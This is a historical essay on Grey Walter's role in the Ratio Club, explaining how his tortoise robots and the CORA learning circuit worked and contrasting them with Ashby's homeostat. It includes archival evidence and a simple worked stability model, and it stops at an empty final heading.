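# Grey Walter in the Ratio Club: his tortoises, Ashby's homeostat and Turing's learning machine

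## The Ratio Club and Walter's part in it

William Grey Walter (1910–1977) was a British physiologist who studied the brain's electrical activity. In 1949 he joined the Ratio Club, a small London dining club where brain scientists, engineers and mathematicians discussed cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The club met regularly until 1955 and once more in 1958. Its members included the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, the mathematician Alan Turing and the physiologist Horace Barlow.

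Walter is now known for the small wheeled robots, or tortoises, that he built in those years, but his profession was electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of brain waves through electrodes on the scalp. Hans Berger published the first paper on EEG in 1929, and Walter took up the subject at Cambridge a few years later, while working on muscle contraction under the physiologist Edgar Adrian. Boden writes in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises* that he became the first director of physiology at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol in 1939, discovered the delta and theta rhythms (two kinds of slow brain wave), founded the EEG Society in 1943, and organised the first EEG congress and started the field's journal in 1947.

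### Cybernetics, the war and Kenneth Craik

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics in a 1948 book. The central idea of cybernetics was negative feedback, which means using the difference between a system's state and a target state to reduce that difference. An automatic gun mount, for example, compares the direction of the barrel with the direction of the target and drives the barrel to close the gap, with less drive as the gap shrinks. If the correction is too late or too strong, the barrel swings past the target, has to come back, and may keep swinging. Many people took the main hypothesis of cybernetics to be that the nervous system corrects itself in the same way. Ashby had published a version of this hypothesis in 1940, three years before Wiener and his colleagues arrived at it independently.

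Several of the club's future members learned to think in these terms during the Second World War. Britain did little biological research for the war effort, so biologists received some training in electronics and went to work on radar and communications. *The Ratio Club* (Husbands and Holland, 2008), the most detailed history of the club, traces many of the club's ideas to that experience. A radar set is a kind of artificial sense organ. It has to pick a faint echo out of noise, and the biologists began to see that the theory behind this might also apply to the eye. At least nine future members did radar research, including Walter. The zoologist John Pringle, barely thirty, was for a while in charge of all airborne radar development in Britain. John Bates, the neurologist who later founded the club, worked on gunnery with the psychologist William Hick. They studied how a gunner, as part of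 a feedback loop, follows a moving target by eye.

The war also left behind cheap components. Harold Shipton, a farm labourer whom the RAF had trained in radar, went to the Burden before his discharge to find out why Walter was buying so much surplus military electronics. He stayed, turned Walter's rather imprecise designs into working equipment, and joined the club with him.

The strongest influence on Walter was Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist at Cambridge. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), Craik argued that the mind is a machine that builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to try out actions before taking them. He saw no reason in principle why a man-made device could not predict, recognise or remember. This led to what he called the synthetic method, which tests an idea about the brain by building a device that works on the same principle. If the device behaves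 as expected, the proposed mechanism is sufficient to produce the behaviour, but the brain may use a different one.

Craik was working on gun aiming when he visited the Burden to use Walter's electronic equipment, and Walter later said their wartime conversations had first inspired the tortoises. Craik died at 31 in a cycling accident on the last day of the war in Europe. When Wiener called at the Burden in June 1947, Walter wrote to Adrian that the Americans were thinking along Craik's lines with "much less sparkle and humour". Bates also felt the loss. His notes for the club's first meeting include the words "No Craik", underlined three times, and someone at the meeting proposed the name Craik Club. The members settled on Ratio, which Albert Uttley, a researcher at the military radar establishment in Malvern, took from the Latin word for computation or the faculty of reasoning.

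### How Bates founded the club

From 18 to 22 July 1949 the Society for Experimental Biology held a symposium in Cambridge on the mechanisms of animal behaviour. Bates, who worked at the National Hospital for Nervous Diseases in London, came away convinced that people needed somewhere to discuss cybernetics freely. On 27 July he wrote to Walter proposing a dining club. He said he knew about fifteen people "who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". He suggested that they meet once a quarter, eat a simple meal for five shillings, then turn their chairs towards a blackboard while one of them opened a discussion more or less unprepared. The letter named twelve people besides Bates. He had already approached everyone on his list except Uttley, and they supported the idea.

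Walter replied by return of post, welcoming the plan and suggesting that the first meeting be held in September, when his friend Warren McCulloch would be in England. McCulloch was the American neuropsychiatrist who in 1943, with Walter Pitts, had published a mathematical theory of networks of nerve cells. On 3 August Bates told the engineer John Westcott that the physicist Donald MacKay had made the same suggestion as Walter. At the end of the month Bates met McCulloch at an EEG conference in Paris and secured him as the speaker.

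Boden gives a different account of the founding, in which Bates and MacKay thought of the club on a train after visiting Walter. The letter of 27 July, which Bates wrote within days of the symposium, suggests that the idea arose in Cambridge. In neither account was the idea Walter's. Walter was a founding member, but it was Bates who founded the club, invited the members, found the room, ran the meetings and kept the papers.

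The first meeting took place on 14 September 1949 in a basement at the hospital in Queen Square. Boden puts it in December, and Husbands and Holland (2012), in *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians*, give 13 September. The table of meetings in their earlier history, which they compiled from Bates's archive and other members' records, has the 14th, as do Powell and Harper (1995) in their *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of John A. V. Bates*. Ashby wrote in his journal on 20 September that he had attended six days earlier, which settles the matter. The dates given here for the club's meetings come from the table.

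McCulloch spoke on "Finality and Form in Nervous Activity", a popular lecture he had first given in 1946, and almost everyone was disappointed. Bates complained to Walter that McCulloch kept chunks of "purple stuff" ready to recite, and Ashby thought the club had little to learn from him. Walter was the only one of the seventeen founding members to miss the talk, because of the birth of a son. He told Bates he had been busy with the delivery of "a male homeostat", a reference to Ashby's new machine. He did see McCulloch that week, when McCulloch went on to Bristol. The members eventually changed their minds about McCulloch and devoted an evening to his work in July 1953.

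### Members and rules

Bates wanted members who were already using cybernetic ideas in their own work, and no professors. Junior scientists in British universities in 1949 could not easily contradict senior ones, and Bates wanted members to argue freely. A member who became a professor was supposed to resign. In 1952 Ashby proposed the anatomist J. Z. Young for membership despite this rule. Donald Sholl, a member who worked in the department Young headed, wrote to Bates in protest, and Young remained a guest. Ashby also wanted to turn the club into an open scientific society, and the others resisted that too.

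At the first meeting Bates observed that the club had no sociologists, no professors and no northerners. Before the evening was over Pringle and the physicist Thomas Gold had proposed Turing, who worked at Manchester. Pringle thought that a mathematician would keep the biologists in order. Everyone agreed, and Turing accepted. Boden has him joining only after a guest talk in December 1950, but the table shows him giving a member's introductory talk on 21 April of that year, and Powell and Harper also have him joining after the first meeting. The mathematician Philip Woodward and the physiologist William Rushton came in at about the same time as Turing. The statistician I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague, came as a guest in December 1950, enjoyed himself, and asked to join. He was the twenty-first member and the last. (Powell and Harper mention a maximum of fifteen, which does not fit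 the names that they list themselves.)

Bates had hoped for half biologists and half engineers, but about twelve of the twenty-one members worked mainly on the brain, nerves or behaviour, and nine came from mathematics, physics or engineering. This gave the club a different character from the Macy conferences, the American meetings on cybernetics that McCulloch chaired. Discussion at those meetings ranged into psychology and sociology, whereas *The origins of British cybernetics* (Holland and Husbands, 2011) describes the London club as concentrating on applying cybernetics and information theory, Claude Shannon's new mathematics of messages, to biology and the brain.

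### What Walter contributed

For the first few months the members took turns to introduce themselves, in an order that Bates drew from a table of random numbers. After that each evening had a subject. The surviving records connect Walter with these occasions:

| Date | Walter's part |
|---|---|
| 15 December 1949 | Introductory talk on his newly built tortoises |
| 18 May 1950 | One of five speakers on pattern recognition |
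| 22 February 1951 | Talk on adaptive behaviour |
| November 1951 | Letter to Bates proposing meetings in members' laboratories |
| 6 November 1952 | Opened a discussion of Ashby's book *Design for a Brain* |
| 6–7 May 1955 | The club visited the Burden, on a tour that also took in Malvern and Ashby's hospital near Gloucester |

For the evening on pattern recognition, Walter handed round hasty notes surveying the kinds of problem and the available techniques. He wrote that skill at finding patterns goes with intelligence, citing the hardest items in Raven's Matrices, a test in which the symmetry is abstract and not visible in the drawing.

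Walter spoke on four evenings, near the middle of the club's range. By the same table, MacKay spoke on six, Woodward and Sholl on five, Turing on three and Ashby on two. Ashby also steered the discussions by circulating two lists of suggested topics in 1950. Walter's talk in February 1951 took up two of Ashby's questions: how far machines could imitate the phenomena of life, and how far they had succeeded in imitating the conditioned reflex.

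Walter's letter of November 1951 had more effect on how the club ran than any of his talks. He was struggling to pay for travel from Bristol, and suggested holding some meetings in members' laboratories, where they could also see the equipment working. Others also found it hard to attend, and Woodward had to use part of his annual leave. In December Bates told the members that the club's ideas were thriving but its attendance was poor, since half or more of them, mostly those from outside London, had missed each of the last three meetings. They agreed to meet six or seven times a year, twice outside London, and to hear two papers in an evening.

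Pringle organised the first of the outside meetings, at Cambridge in May 1952. The club's group photograph was taken there, but Walter is not in it. The second meeting, at the Burden that October, fell through because too many members had to teach, and Walter's discussion of Ashby's book moved to London in November. The club did not visit his laboratory until 1955, three and a half years after his letter.

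### Decline and reunion

The table lists ten meetings in 1950, four in 1953, three in 1954 and two in 1955. Powell and Harper record papers for another meeting, on 19 January 1956, which the table omits. Distance had been a problem from the start, and the members now had growing families and more demanding careers. Turing died in 1954. Husbands and Holland add that cybernetics had become respectable, with Adrian praising it in a presidential address to the Royal Society, and that the pleasure of belonging to a slightly disreputable group had gone. That is their interpretation, but the members complain about travel and leave in their own letters.

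Bates called a reunion for 27 November 1958, after a symposium on the mechanisation of thought that Uttley had organised at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington. Nine members came: Bates, Barlow, the neurologist George Dawson, Hick, MacKay, Sholl, the psychiatrist Eliot Slater, Uttley and Woodward. Bates noted that Walter, Westcott and the physiologist Pat Merton had sent regrets, and that Ashby and the psychiatrist Turner McLardy had expressed a lack of interest. Those present suggested some younger members, among them the psychologist Richard Gregory, but the club did not meet again.

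### The club's place in British cybernetics

Husbands and Holland call the club "a hub of British cybernetics" and regard it as the most powerful and influential group of its kind in the country. Williams (2024) disagrees, arguing in the Oxford thesis *A serendipity of mavericks* that the club was the most visible part of British cybernetics but not the most significant, and that earlier historians neglected the rest by concentrating on it. His history covers the period from the end of the war to the Teddington symposium and includes early computing, information theory and the philosophy of mind. In a lecture reported in the Royal Signals Institution's *Turing, Cybernetics and the Forgotten Histories of AI* (2025), Williams traced cybernetics to Britain's wartime experience of the V-1 flying bomb and of automated, radar-directed anti-aircraft guns.

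The best evidence that the club was a "hub" is the quality of its members. The first London symposium on information theory, in September 1950, led to 22 full papers in a new American journal, and club members wrote 14 of them. But the club was then only a year old, and many of its members had been working on such questions since the war, so the figure is better evidence that Bates chose good members than that his dinners produced the work. The clearest case of a member whose research the club did redirect is Barlow, who said so himself.

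Husbands and Holland themselves supply some of the case against. Outsiders read the published transcripts of the Macy conferences, but the Ratio Club kept no detailed record of its discussions, so it could influence others only through its twenty-one members. Bates admitted at the first meeting that he had chosen them somewhat arbitrarily from among his friends. The sociologist Andrew Pickering, whom Carrigan (2019) quotes in *Cybernetics and the dual-edged sword of disciplinarity*, calls the club "interinstitutional". Its members came from hospitals, universities and military laboratories, but it belonged to none of these institutions. That freedom suited the conversation, but it also left the club without students to train or posts to fill. Williams's view fits this record better as a judgement on the club as an organisation.

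Walter met Wiener and McCulloch in the United States in 1946, and he corresponded with McCulloch from 1947 until 1960. He began building his first tortoises around Easter 1948, more than a year before Bates wrote to him, so they did not originate in the club, though it could give them an early and expert audience.

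## Walter's tortoises: how they worked and what they showed

Walter built the tortoises to test whether the brain's abilities depend less on the number of its units than on the richness of the connections between them. He estimated that the human brain has about ten billion nerve cells, and he saw no practical prospect of building a working model with as many parts. But if connections mattered more, a machine with only two or three elements might already behave in varied and lifelike ways.

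Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003), quotes Walter's estimate that a thousand elements can be connected in about 10^300,000 different ways. One reaches roughly that figure by supposing that each element may or may not send signals to each of the other 999, which allows 999,000 possible links and 2^999,000 patterns. For a creature with just two nerve cells, A and B, Walter counted seven modes:

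| Mode | State of the cells | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| O | Neither is active | None |
| A | Only A is active | Type a |
| B | Only B is active | Type b |
| A+B | Both are active, independently | a and b mixed |
| A→B | A drives B | b, subordinate to A |
| A←B | B drives A | a, subordinate to B |
| A↔B | Each drives the other | a and b in alternation |

Four of the seven modes have both cells active and differ only in how the cells are connected. Walter thought an observer could identify the first four modes in the table by watching, but could tell the last three apart only by interfering with the system.

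### The machine

Walter built the first two tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, in a back room of his house with help from his wife Vivian, also an EEG researcher. He took some of the gears from old clocks and gas meters. In 1951 his technician, W. J. "Bunny" Warren, made six more to a professional standard. Walter gave them all the mock-biological name *Machina speculatrix* because they explored their surroundings.

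Each tortoise had three wheels, one at the front and two trailing behind. One motor drove the front wheel forwards, and another turned it about its vertical axis, always in the same direction and through full circles. A photocell (a light sensor) sat on top of the steering column, so it always faced the way the front wheel was pointing, and a shroud admitted light only from that direction. The shell hung from a rubber mount, and a knock or a steep slope would shift it and close a switch.

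Two miniature valves, or vacuum tubes, stood in for the nerve cells. The photocell fed the first valve, which fed the second, so a given light had a much stronger effect on the second. Each valve worked a relay, an electrically operated switch. A relay sent current to the driving motor when it was on and to the steering motor when it was off. Relay 2 could run a motor at full speed. Relay 1 drew its current through a small headlamp and a resistor, so it could run a motor at only about half speed.

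In the dark, relay 1 was on and relay 2 was off. A moderate light, amplified by both stages, switched relay 2 on. Only a bright light affected the first valve strongly enough to switch relay 1 off. *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, an appendix to Walter's book *The Living Brain* (1953), gives the resulting motor speeds. The letters in the table below come from notes that Walter wrote in about 1960 and that Holland later published in full.

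| Situation | Relay 1 | Relay 2 | Driving motor | Steering motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness: exploration (E) | On | Off | Half speed | Full speed |
| Moderate light: approach (P) | On | On | Full speed | Off |
| Bright light: avoidance (N) | Off | On | Full speed | Half speed |
| Shell displaced: obstacle (O) | Alternates | Alternates | Half and full in turn | Full and half in turn |

### A run towards a lamp

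Suppose a tortoise starts in a dark room, and a lamp at the far side is just bright enough to operate relay 2 from four feet away. At first the tortoise is in pattern E. The front wheel pulls it slowly forwards while turning continuously, so the tortoise moves in loops, like a point on the rim of a rolling wheel, and the photocell sweeps the whole horizon.

At about four feet the photocell detects the lamp and relay 2 switches on. The steering motor stops and the driving motor goes to full speed. With a faint light this lasts only a moment, because a capacitor between the two valves passes on changes in the light much more strongly than a steady level. The tortoise makes a short dash and goes back to scanning. On the next sweep it is a little nearer, and the dash lasts longer. A second connection between the valves carries strong signals steadily, so at close range relay 2 stays on for as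 long as the photocell faces the lamp.

The steering stops at whatever angle it had when the lamp came into view, which is rarely straight ahead. The tortoise curves off course until the photocell loses the lamp. The steering motor then starts again, swings the wheel through nearly a whole turn, and stops with the lamp more directly in front. Each correction leaves a smaller error than the last. Walter admitted that this often looked clumsy, but he gave it as an example of negative feedback.

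The brightness of a lamp falls with the square of the distance, so it is four times as bright at two feet as at four. As the tortoise approaches, the light becomes bright enough to switch relay 1 off. The steering motor then starts at half speed while the driving motor stays at full speed, and the tortoise swerves away (pattern N). It loses the light, scans, finds it again and approaches once more. According to Walter, the tortoise ends up circling the lamp at a distance or leaves for a dimmer one.

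If the tortoise hits something, the displaced shell connects the output of the second valve back to the input of the first. The two valves then stop amplifying and oscillate about once a second, switching the relays between their settings for darkness and for bright light. The tortoise steers hard and pushes gently for about a third of each cycle, then steers gently and pushes hard for the rest. It butts, turns and recoils until the shell swings free, then continues for one more oscillation, which helps it get clear of the obstacle.

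Pattern O overrides the others because oscillating valves cannot pass on a signal from the photocell, although light still shortens the cycle and makes the movements quicker. The override helps the tortoise reach the lamp eventually, since it deals with whatever is in the way. When there were lightweight objects on the floor, a tortoise would gradually push them aside, sometimes leaving them in a neat row against the wall. Walter remarked that this looked very sensible but came only from simple reflexes acting on one another.

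The obstacle circuit is the best evidence for Walter's hypothesis. One extra connection turns the two-valve amplifier into an oscillator, which produces the seventh mode in his list without another valve. But much of the variety in a tortoise's behaviour came from its turning wheel, its loose shell and the layout of the room, and nobody could infer from two valves what a thousand would do. The tortoises demonstrated that a moving body needs very few elements to behave in varied ways, but they did not establish whether brains work this way.

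### Two lamps

Walter claimed much more for the tortoises than light-seeking. His list of the model's animal attributes included "free-will in the sense of unpredictability" and the avoidance of dilemmas. He had in mind the philosophers' puzzle of Buridan's ass, which stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. A machine that steers by comparing two fixed photocells, one on each side, has a similar difficulty with two equal lamps, because both cells receive the same signal. Walter later wrote that Wiener's light-following machine, the "moth", would trundle between two targets and miss both.

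The tortoise had a single rotating photocell, which had to pick up one lamp before the other even when the two were placed symmetrically, so the tortoise never deadlocked between them. Walter said that a machine with two photocells would make a better self-directing missile, because it would keep closer to its beam, but a worse "animal", because it would not search.

Walter's explanations of how the tortoise chooses between lights differ slightly. In a talk quoted in *M. speculatrix*, a web page on his scanning mechanism, he said that the tortoise first visits the light it detects first. In the notes of about 1960 he was more careful, writing that the outcome also depends on the exact angle of the scanner. The machine is deterministic in either case, as he acknowledged. It seems to have "free will" because an onlooker cannot easily tell which way it will go.

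### The evidence of the photographs

Holland checked many of these claims against the archives of the Burden. The most useful items in them are long-exposure photographs, probably from late 1949 or early 1950, in which a tortoise carries a lighted candle on its back and the flame traces its path. A typescript from 1953 or later, *Accomplishments of an Artefact*, seems to contain their captions. A BBC newsreel from early 1950 also survives, but Holland found that part of it runs at double speed and that one tortoise's obstacle response was not working. For Elsie's final run into the hutch, someone had almost certainly disabled the steering so that it would travel straight.

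The photographs are good evidence of light-seeking. They show the loops of pattern E changing to the long, nearly straight runs of pattern P, and two of them show Elsie entering the lighted hutch from different sides. Those two paths are not mirror images, which is consistent with a photocell that turns in only one direction.

The photograph of the two-lamp experiment is more puzzling. Elsie starts midway between two candles, goes to the one on the left and then crosses to the one on the right, so she was certainly not stuck. But Holland could find no light in the right position to keep her on a straight course for the last half of that crossing.

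Another photograph shows a tortoise circling a bright lamp. Walter's caption describes this as a search for an optimum, meaning that the tortoise prefers moderate light to the brightest light. This requires pattern N, which begins when the light becomes too bright. But a run towards a lamp can also end because the tortoise drifts off its aim, which brings on pattern E, and the trail looks the same in both cases. Holland concludes that the tortoise may have been circling because it failed to reach the lamp, not because it was avoiding it.

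Walter's best-known claim concerns the "mirror dance". He originally fitted the headlamp to show whether the steering motor was running, since it goes out when the steering stops. In front of a mirror, the photocell picks up the headlamp's reflection, relay 2 switches on, and the headlamp goes out. The reflection then vanishes, relay 2 switches off, and the headlamp lights again, so the tortoise flickers and jigs. Walter wrote in 1950 that a biologist who saw an animal do this would be justified in crediting it with "a capacity for self-recognition". In a passage quoted in *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance*, he added that the behaviour occurs "always and only" when the tortoise is responding to its own reflection.

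The photograph does not bear this out, though there may well have been a true mirror dance. The brightest light in the photograph is the candle, which stays lit whatever the tortoise does. In a caption for a different picture, Walter describes Elsie chasing the reflection of her candle in a polished fire-screen, so the candles were bright enough to attract the tortoises. The trail in front of the mirror is a regular zigzag, which looks to Holland like the tortoise approaching the reflection and then recoiling from the glass. The drawing Walter published in 1950 shows a much more irregular path.

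Even a perfect photograph of the mirror dance would not show that the tortoise recognised itself. To oscillate, the circuit needs only a light that goes out whenever the photocell detects it. Another tortoise nearly meets that condition, since each one turns off its own headlamp when it detects the other's, and Walter reported that two tortoises face to face also oscillated. He thought this dance looked different from the one at the mirror, but only an observer could tell them apart, because nothing inside the tortoise registers the difference.

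The claim that the tortoises recharged themselves has the least support. Walter had put a 20-watt lamp and a charger in the hutch. When the battery was fresh, the lamp was supposed to trigger pattern N and keep the tortoise out. As the battery ran down, the valves would amplify less, the lamp would no longer trigger pattern N, and the tortoise would drive in and stop on the charger until the battery was full. The principle is sound, but Holland found no record of a complete cycle. Walter wrote that most of the creatures, left alone, "would perish by the wayside". After the lamp set the original hutch on fire, he gave the replacement a lamp but no charger.

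### CORA and learning

A tortoise could not learn, because its responses to light and touch were fixed in its wiring. In 1950 Walter designed a circuit to give it this ability, which he called CORA, for Conditioned Reflex Analogue. He modelled it on Ivan Pavlov's work on dogs, which salivate at the sound of a bell once they have heard it often enough before being fed. Boden notes that Walter had studied conditioning at Cambridge with a visiting team of Pavlov's students.

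With a whistle and a light, the training went as follows:

1. At the start, a flash of light makes the tortoise approach, and a whistle has no effect.
2. The trainer blows the whistle just before each flash. For this to count, the circuit has to hold a trace of the whistle until the flash arrives, and to add up the occasions on which the two coincide.
3. After enough pairings (about twenty, at a demonstration in Paris in January 1951) the whistle alone makes the tortoise approach.
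4. The link fades unless the trainer occasionally repeats the whistle and flash together.

Walter used the same method to link a police whistle to the obstacle response. He blew the whistle and kicked the tortoise, and after about a dozen repetitions it turned aside at the whistle as though it had met a stool. He then tried to teach it that one note of the whistle meant an obstacle and the other food. When he sounded both, it went into a dark part of the room and ran in circles for about five minutes. He compared this to a neurosis, and said that the remedies were rest, switching the circuits off, or cutting the learning circuit out.

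CORA was therefore a real addition, because it made the effect of a signal depend on the machine's history. But it could learn only new triggers for actions that the tortoise could already perform, and it was poor at telling similar signals apart.

Accounts differ on what CORA physically was. Boden describes a box on a workbench that Walter connected to a tortoise's circuitry but never built into a moving tortoise. But Walter described trials with a moving model that carried a learning device, and *W. Grey Walter and his Turtle Robots* describes a robot with the tortoise's body and an added sound detector, which Walter called *Machina docilis*, the teachable machine. In the catalogue entry *Conditioned Reflex Analogue, 'CORA', England, 1950-1953*, the Science Museum Group dates the surviving box, which Warren built, to about 1953. The simplest explanation is that Walter put an early version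 into a tortoise and had the box made later for demonstrations.

### The club's response

Walter spoke to the club in February 1951, a few weeks after the Paris demonstration. The talk fell between his two Scientific American articles, "An Imitation of Life" (May 1950) and "A Machine that Learns" (August 1951), which introduced the tortoise and the learning machine to the public. There is no record of what he said, but the two questions he took from Ashby, on imitating life and on the conditioned reflex, closely match the two machines. Ashby had also asked which features of the conditioned reflex nobody had yet managed to imitate, and the trouble with the two notes suggests one answer.

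The members had known about the tortoises since Walter's introductory talk in December 1949, and he brought one to at least one meeting. According to Husbands and Holland, Gold was fascinated and wondered whether the same principle could produce a lawnmower that worked by itself.

Other members were less pleased, which Boden attributes to the publicity. Walter was showing Elmer and Elsie to journalists in the same month as his introductory talk. One newspaper said that toys which could feed themselves, sleep, think and climb stairs might be in Christmas stockings in 1950. Boden does not name the members who objected, so it is hard to judge how widespread the feeling was. The club still gave Walter further evenings.

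The last of these machines Walter is known to have built was IRMA, the Innate Releasing Mechanism Analogue, in about 1953. Students of animal behaviour used the term "innate releasing mechanism" for an inborn tendency to respond to a particular stimulus in a particular way. Walter was most interested in stimuli that came from another robot's actions, which might allow machines to coordinate their behaviour. Boden says the club saw IRMA in 1955. This was probably during its visit to the Burden that May.

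### Neglect and rediscovery

For nearly thirty years most scientists regarded the tortoises as toys, partly because of the publicity and partly because Walter never published a full technical account. Even *The Living Brain* was largely the work of his father, who wrote it from Walter's notes and conversation. Holland thinks nobody could have worked out from the published sources alone exactly how a tortoise produced each kind of behaviour. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments about very simple wheeled machines, does not list *The Living Brain* among its references, an omission the Bactra Review calls odd.

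The tortoises' reputation changed with the rise of behaviour-based robotics in the later 1980s. Most earlier robots had worked from an internal model of the world and a plan of action. The roboticist Rodney Brooks instead built machines with what he called a subsumption architecture: layers of simple behaviours, each linking sensors directly to motors, with some layers able to override others. Boden considers the scheme in Walter's notes of about 1960 equivalent, since they explain how a tortoise uses four reflex patterns, some of which take priority over others, to get past an obstacle to a light.

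The comparison is fair as a description of behaviour, but the engineering differs. Brooks designed the connections by which one layer suppresses another, whereas in the tortoise pattern O takes priority because oscillating valves happen to be useless as amplifiers. Brooks drew on Walter's work, according to *W. Grey Walter and his Turtle Robots*.

Holland, who modelled two working replicas on a surviving 1951 tortoise, calls the originals the first biologically inspired robots and the first behaviour-based ones. Popular writers have gone further, as in Nautilus's *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics*. Some roboticists are less impressed. A caption at Carnegie Mellon University, *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie*, likens the tortoises' responses to bacterial "intelligence". It also describes them dancing near the hutch until their batteries ran low and then going in, but Holland could not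 find a record of that cycle.

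## Ashby's homeostat and how it differed from the tortoises

Walter had fixed the tortoises' responses in advance, whereas Ashby wanted to explain how an animal learns suitable responses. His example in *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) is a kitten meeting a fire for the first time. It may walk almost into the flames, spit at them or dab at them with a paw. Later it sits where the fire warms it without burning it. Ashby asked what kind of mechanism could change its own behaviour like this, and why the change is usually for the better.

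Ashby had been working on the question for years before the club existed. In 1944 he wrote to Craik about a suggestion in *The Nature of Explanation* that a brain with random connections might become orderly through experience. According to Husbands and Holland, he told Craik he had established this, provided that "orderly" meant organised to preserve itself and not to destroy itself. He then built the homeostat to demonstrate the principle. Steve Battle's *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* dates its completion to March 1948, about the time Walter began the first tortoises.

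### The machine and its two feedback loops

The homeostat had four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. A wire on the magnet dipped into a trough of water with a voltage across it, and picked up a voltage that depended on how far and in which direction the magnet had turned. A valve converted this voltage into an output current roughly proportional to the magnet's distance from its central position.

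Each unit sent its current to the other three and also back to itself. The four currents reaching a unit flowed through four coils, which together turned its magnet. Before reaching the coils, each current passed through a commutator, which set which way it pushed the magnet, and a potentiometer, which set how much of it got through.

These connections formed a continuous feedback loop. When one magnet moved, its current moved the others, and their currents then moved it. With some settings the magnets came to rest at the centre and returned there after a push, but with others the feedback amplified every movement and the magnets swung to the ends of their travel.

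A second feedback loop changed the settings. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, its current became strong enough to close a relay, which moved a stepping switch (a uniselector) to its next position. Each of the switch's 25 positions gave the unit's incoming connections a different set of directions and strengths. Ashby took these values from a published table of random numbers, so he did not design any position to correct a particular fault. The switch stepped every two or three seconds until the magnet came back within its limits. With one switch on each of its four units, the machine had 25⁴ (390,625) combinations of settings.

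The switch had to pause long enough between steps for a good setting to bring the magnet back, but not so long that a bad setting could do serious damage.

### Essential variables and ultrastability

The magnets' positions represented what Ashby called essential variables, the quantities that must stay within limits for an animal to survive. Shortening a man's hair from four inches to one is a trivial change, but he will soon die if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30. Ashby defined survival as behaviour that takes no essential variable outside its limits.

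An ultrastable system can regain stability by changing its own settings whenever an essential variable leaves its limits. It discards any settings that drive the variable to a limit and keeps the first that do not. *Homeostatic Adaptive Networks* (Hywel Williams, 2006) quotes a later definition in which Ashby described a fast feedback loop between organism and environment and a much slower one that acts only intermittently. In an animal, the slow loop has to start before the variable reaches a fatal value, so the limit that triggers a change must lie between the normal range and that value.

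Ashby compared the homeostat with an aircraft's automatic pilot. If an engineer connects an ordinary autopilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it will increase any roll until the aircraft crashes. A homeostat in its place would also increase the roll at first, but once the roll passed the limit, it would change its settings until one of them brought the aircraft level. This method is risky because the aircraft has to survive the wrong settings first.

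### Reversing a connection

Ashby tested the homeostat by disturbing it. In one experiment he let two units act on each other. He controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand, and a uniselector controlled the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. The pair was stable, and when he pushed magnet 2, magnet 1 moved the same way.

He then reversed the connection that he controlled. The magnets moved further and further until they crossed their limits, and the uniselector stepped to a new position, which happened to be stable. When he pushed magnet 2 again, magnet 1 moved the opposite way. The uniselector had reversed the other connection, which compensated for his reversal. He repeated the experiment, and this time the uniselector had to step three times.

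In a further test, Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could only move together. This made the system unstable, and the uniselectors stepped until it was stable again. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place. This test is better evidence of adaptation than the reversed connection, since Ashby thought of it only after he built the machine and so could not have prepared the machine for it.

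### A worked example

The following model is a simplification. It has two magnets instead of four, and it ignores their inertia. Let x and y be their distances from the centre:

dx/dt = −x + ay

dy/dt = −y + bx

The first term in each equation pulls the magnet back to the centre, and the second is the push from the other magnet. To see whether a disturbance dies away, suppose that x and y both change in proportion to e^(λt). Substituting this into the equations gives (λ + 1)² = ab, so λ = −1 ± √(ab). The disturbance dies away if both values of λ have a negative real part, which happens exactly when ab is below 1. If ab is negative, the magnets swing back and forth as they settle.

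Start with a = 2 and b = −1. The product ab is −2, so the system is stable. Now reverse b to +1. The product becomes 2, and one value of λ is −1 + 1.41 = 0.41. A disturbance in that direction grows by about half in each unit of time, until a magnet crosses its limit. The model then draws a new value of a at random from four possibilities, with b still at +1:

| New a | ab | Result |
|---|---|---|
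| −2 | −2 | Settles, with swings |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | Settles, with swings |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Settles slowly, without swings |
| 2 | 2 | Runs away, so the model draws again |

If the first draw is 2, a magnet crosses its limit again and the model draws again. If the second draw is −2, the system settles and the search stops. Three of the four values let the system settle, so the search takes 4/3 draws on average.

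The model does not search for the best value or the one that comes closest to restoring the old behaviour. It would also stop at 0.5, which weakens the connection without changing its direction. If every value on the list were 2 or more, it would never stop.

### Hick's objection

Hick raised this difficulty in 1947, before the homeostat existed. He had read a note by Ashby on equilibrium and begun writing to him about the mathematics. In Ashby's early version of the theory, the system went through a series of "breaks", each changing how it behaved. Hick wrote that he was "not entirely happy" with the conclusion that a long enough series would end, by chance, in a stable equilibrium. Ashby replied that he had no rigorous proof, but had little doubt that it was true in a "rough and ready, practical way".

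Husbands and Holland regard the homeostat as an existence proof that the mechanism could work. It is, but it does not answer Hick in general, because random changes can reach stability only if some of the available settings are stable. *Design for a Brain* quotes the biologist Herbert Jennings on this condition. Jennings had watched *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal, respond to a cloud of irritating particles. It bent aside, then reversed the current of water around its mouth, then shrank into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. Jennings wrote that an animal changing its behaviour like this will eventually find relief, "provided such a condition exists".

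By 1952 Ashby was claiming much more, that living organisms must be ultrastable. If an animal behaves regularly in one way and later regularly in another, he argued, some variable inside it must have held one value and then jumped to another. This is plausible for any machine that obeys fixed laws. But to reach ultrastability, Ashby also assumed that animals adapt by trial and error, and that each new trial is merely different from the last, not better. An animal that used its mistakes to choose its next attempt would not fit the argument. He also admitted that there was almost no direct evidence of such jumping variables in living organisms. The homeostat therefore showed that random changes can produce adaptation, but it left open whether brains rely on them.

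### The problem of scale

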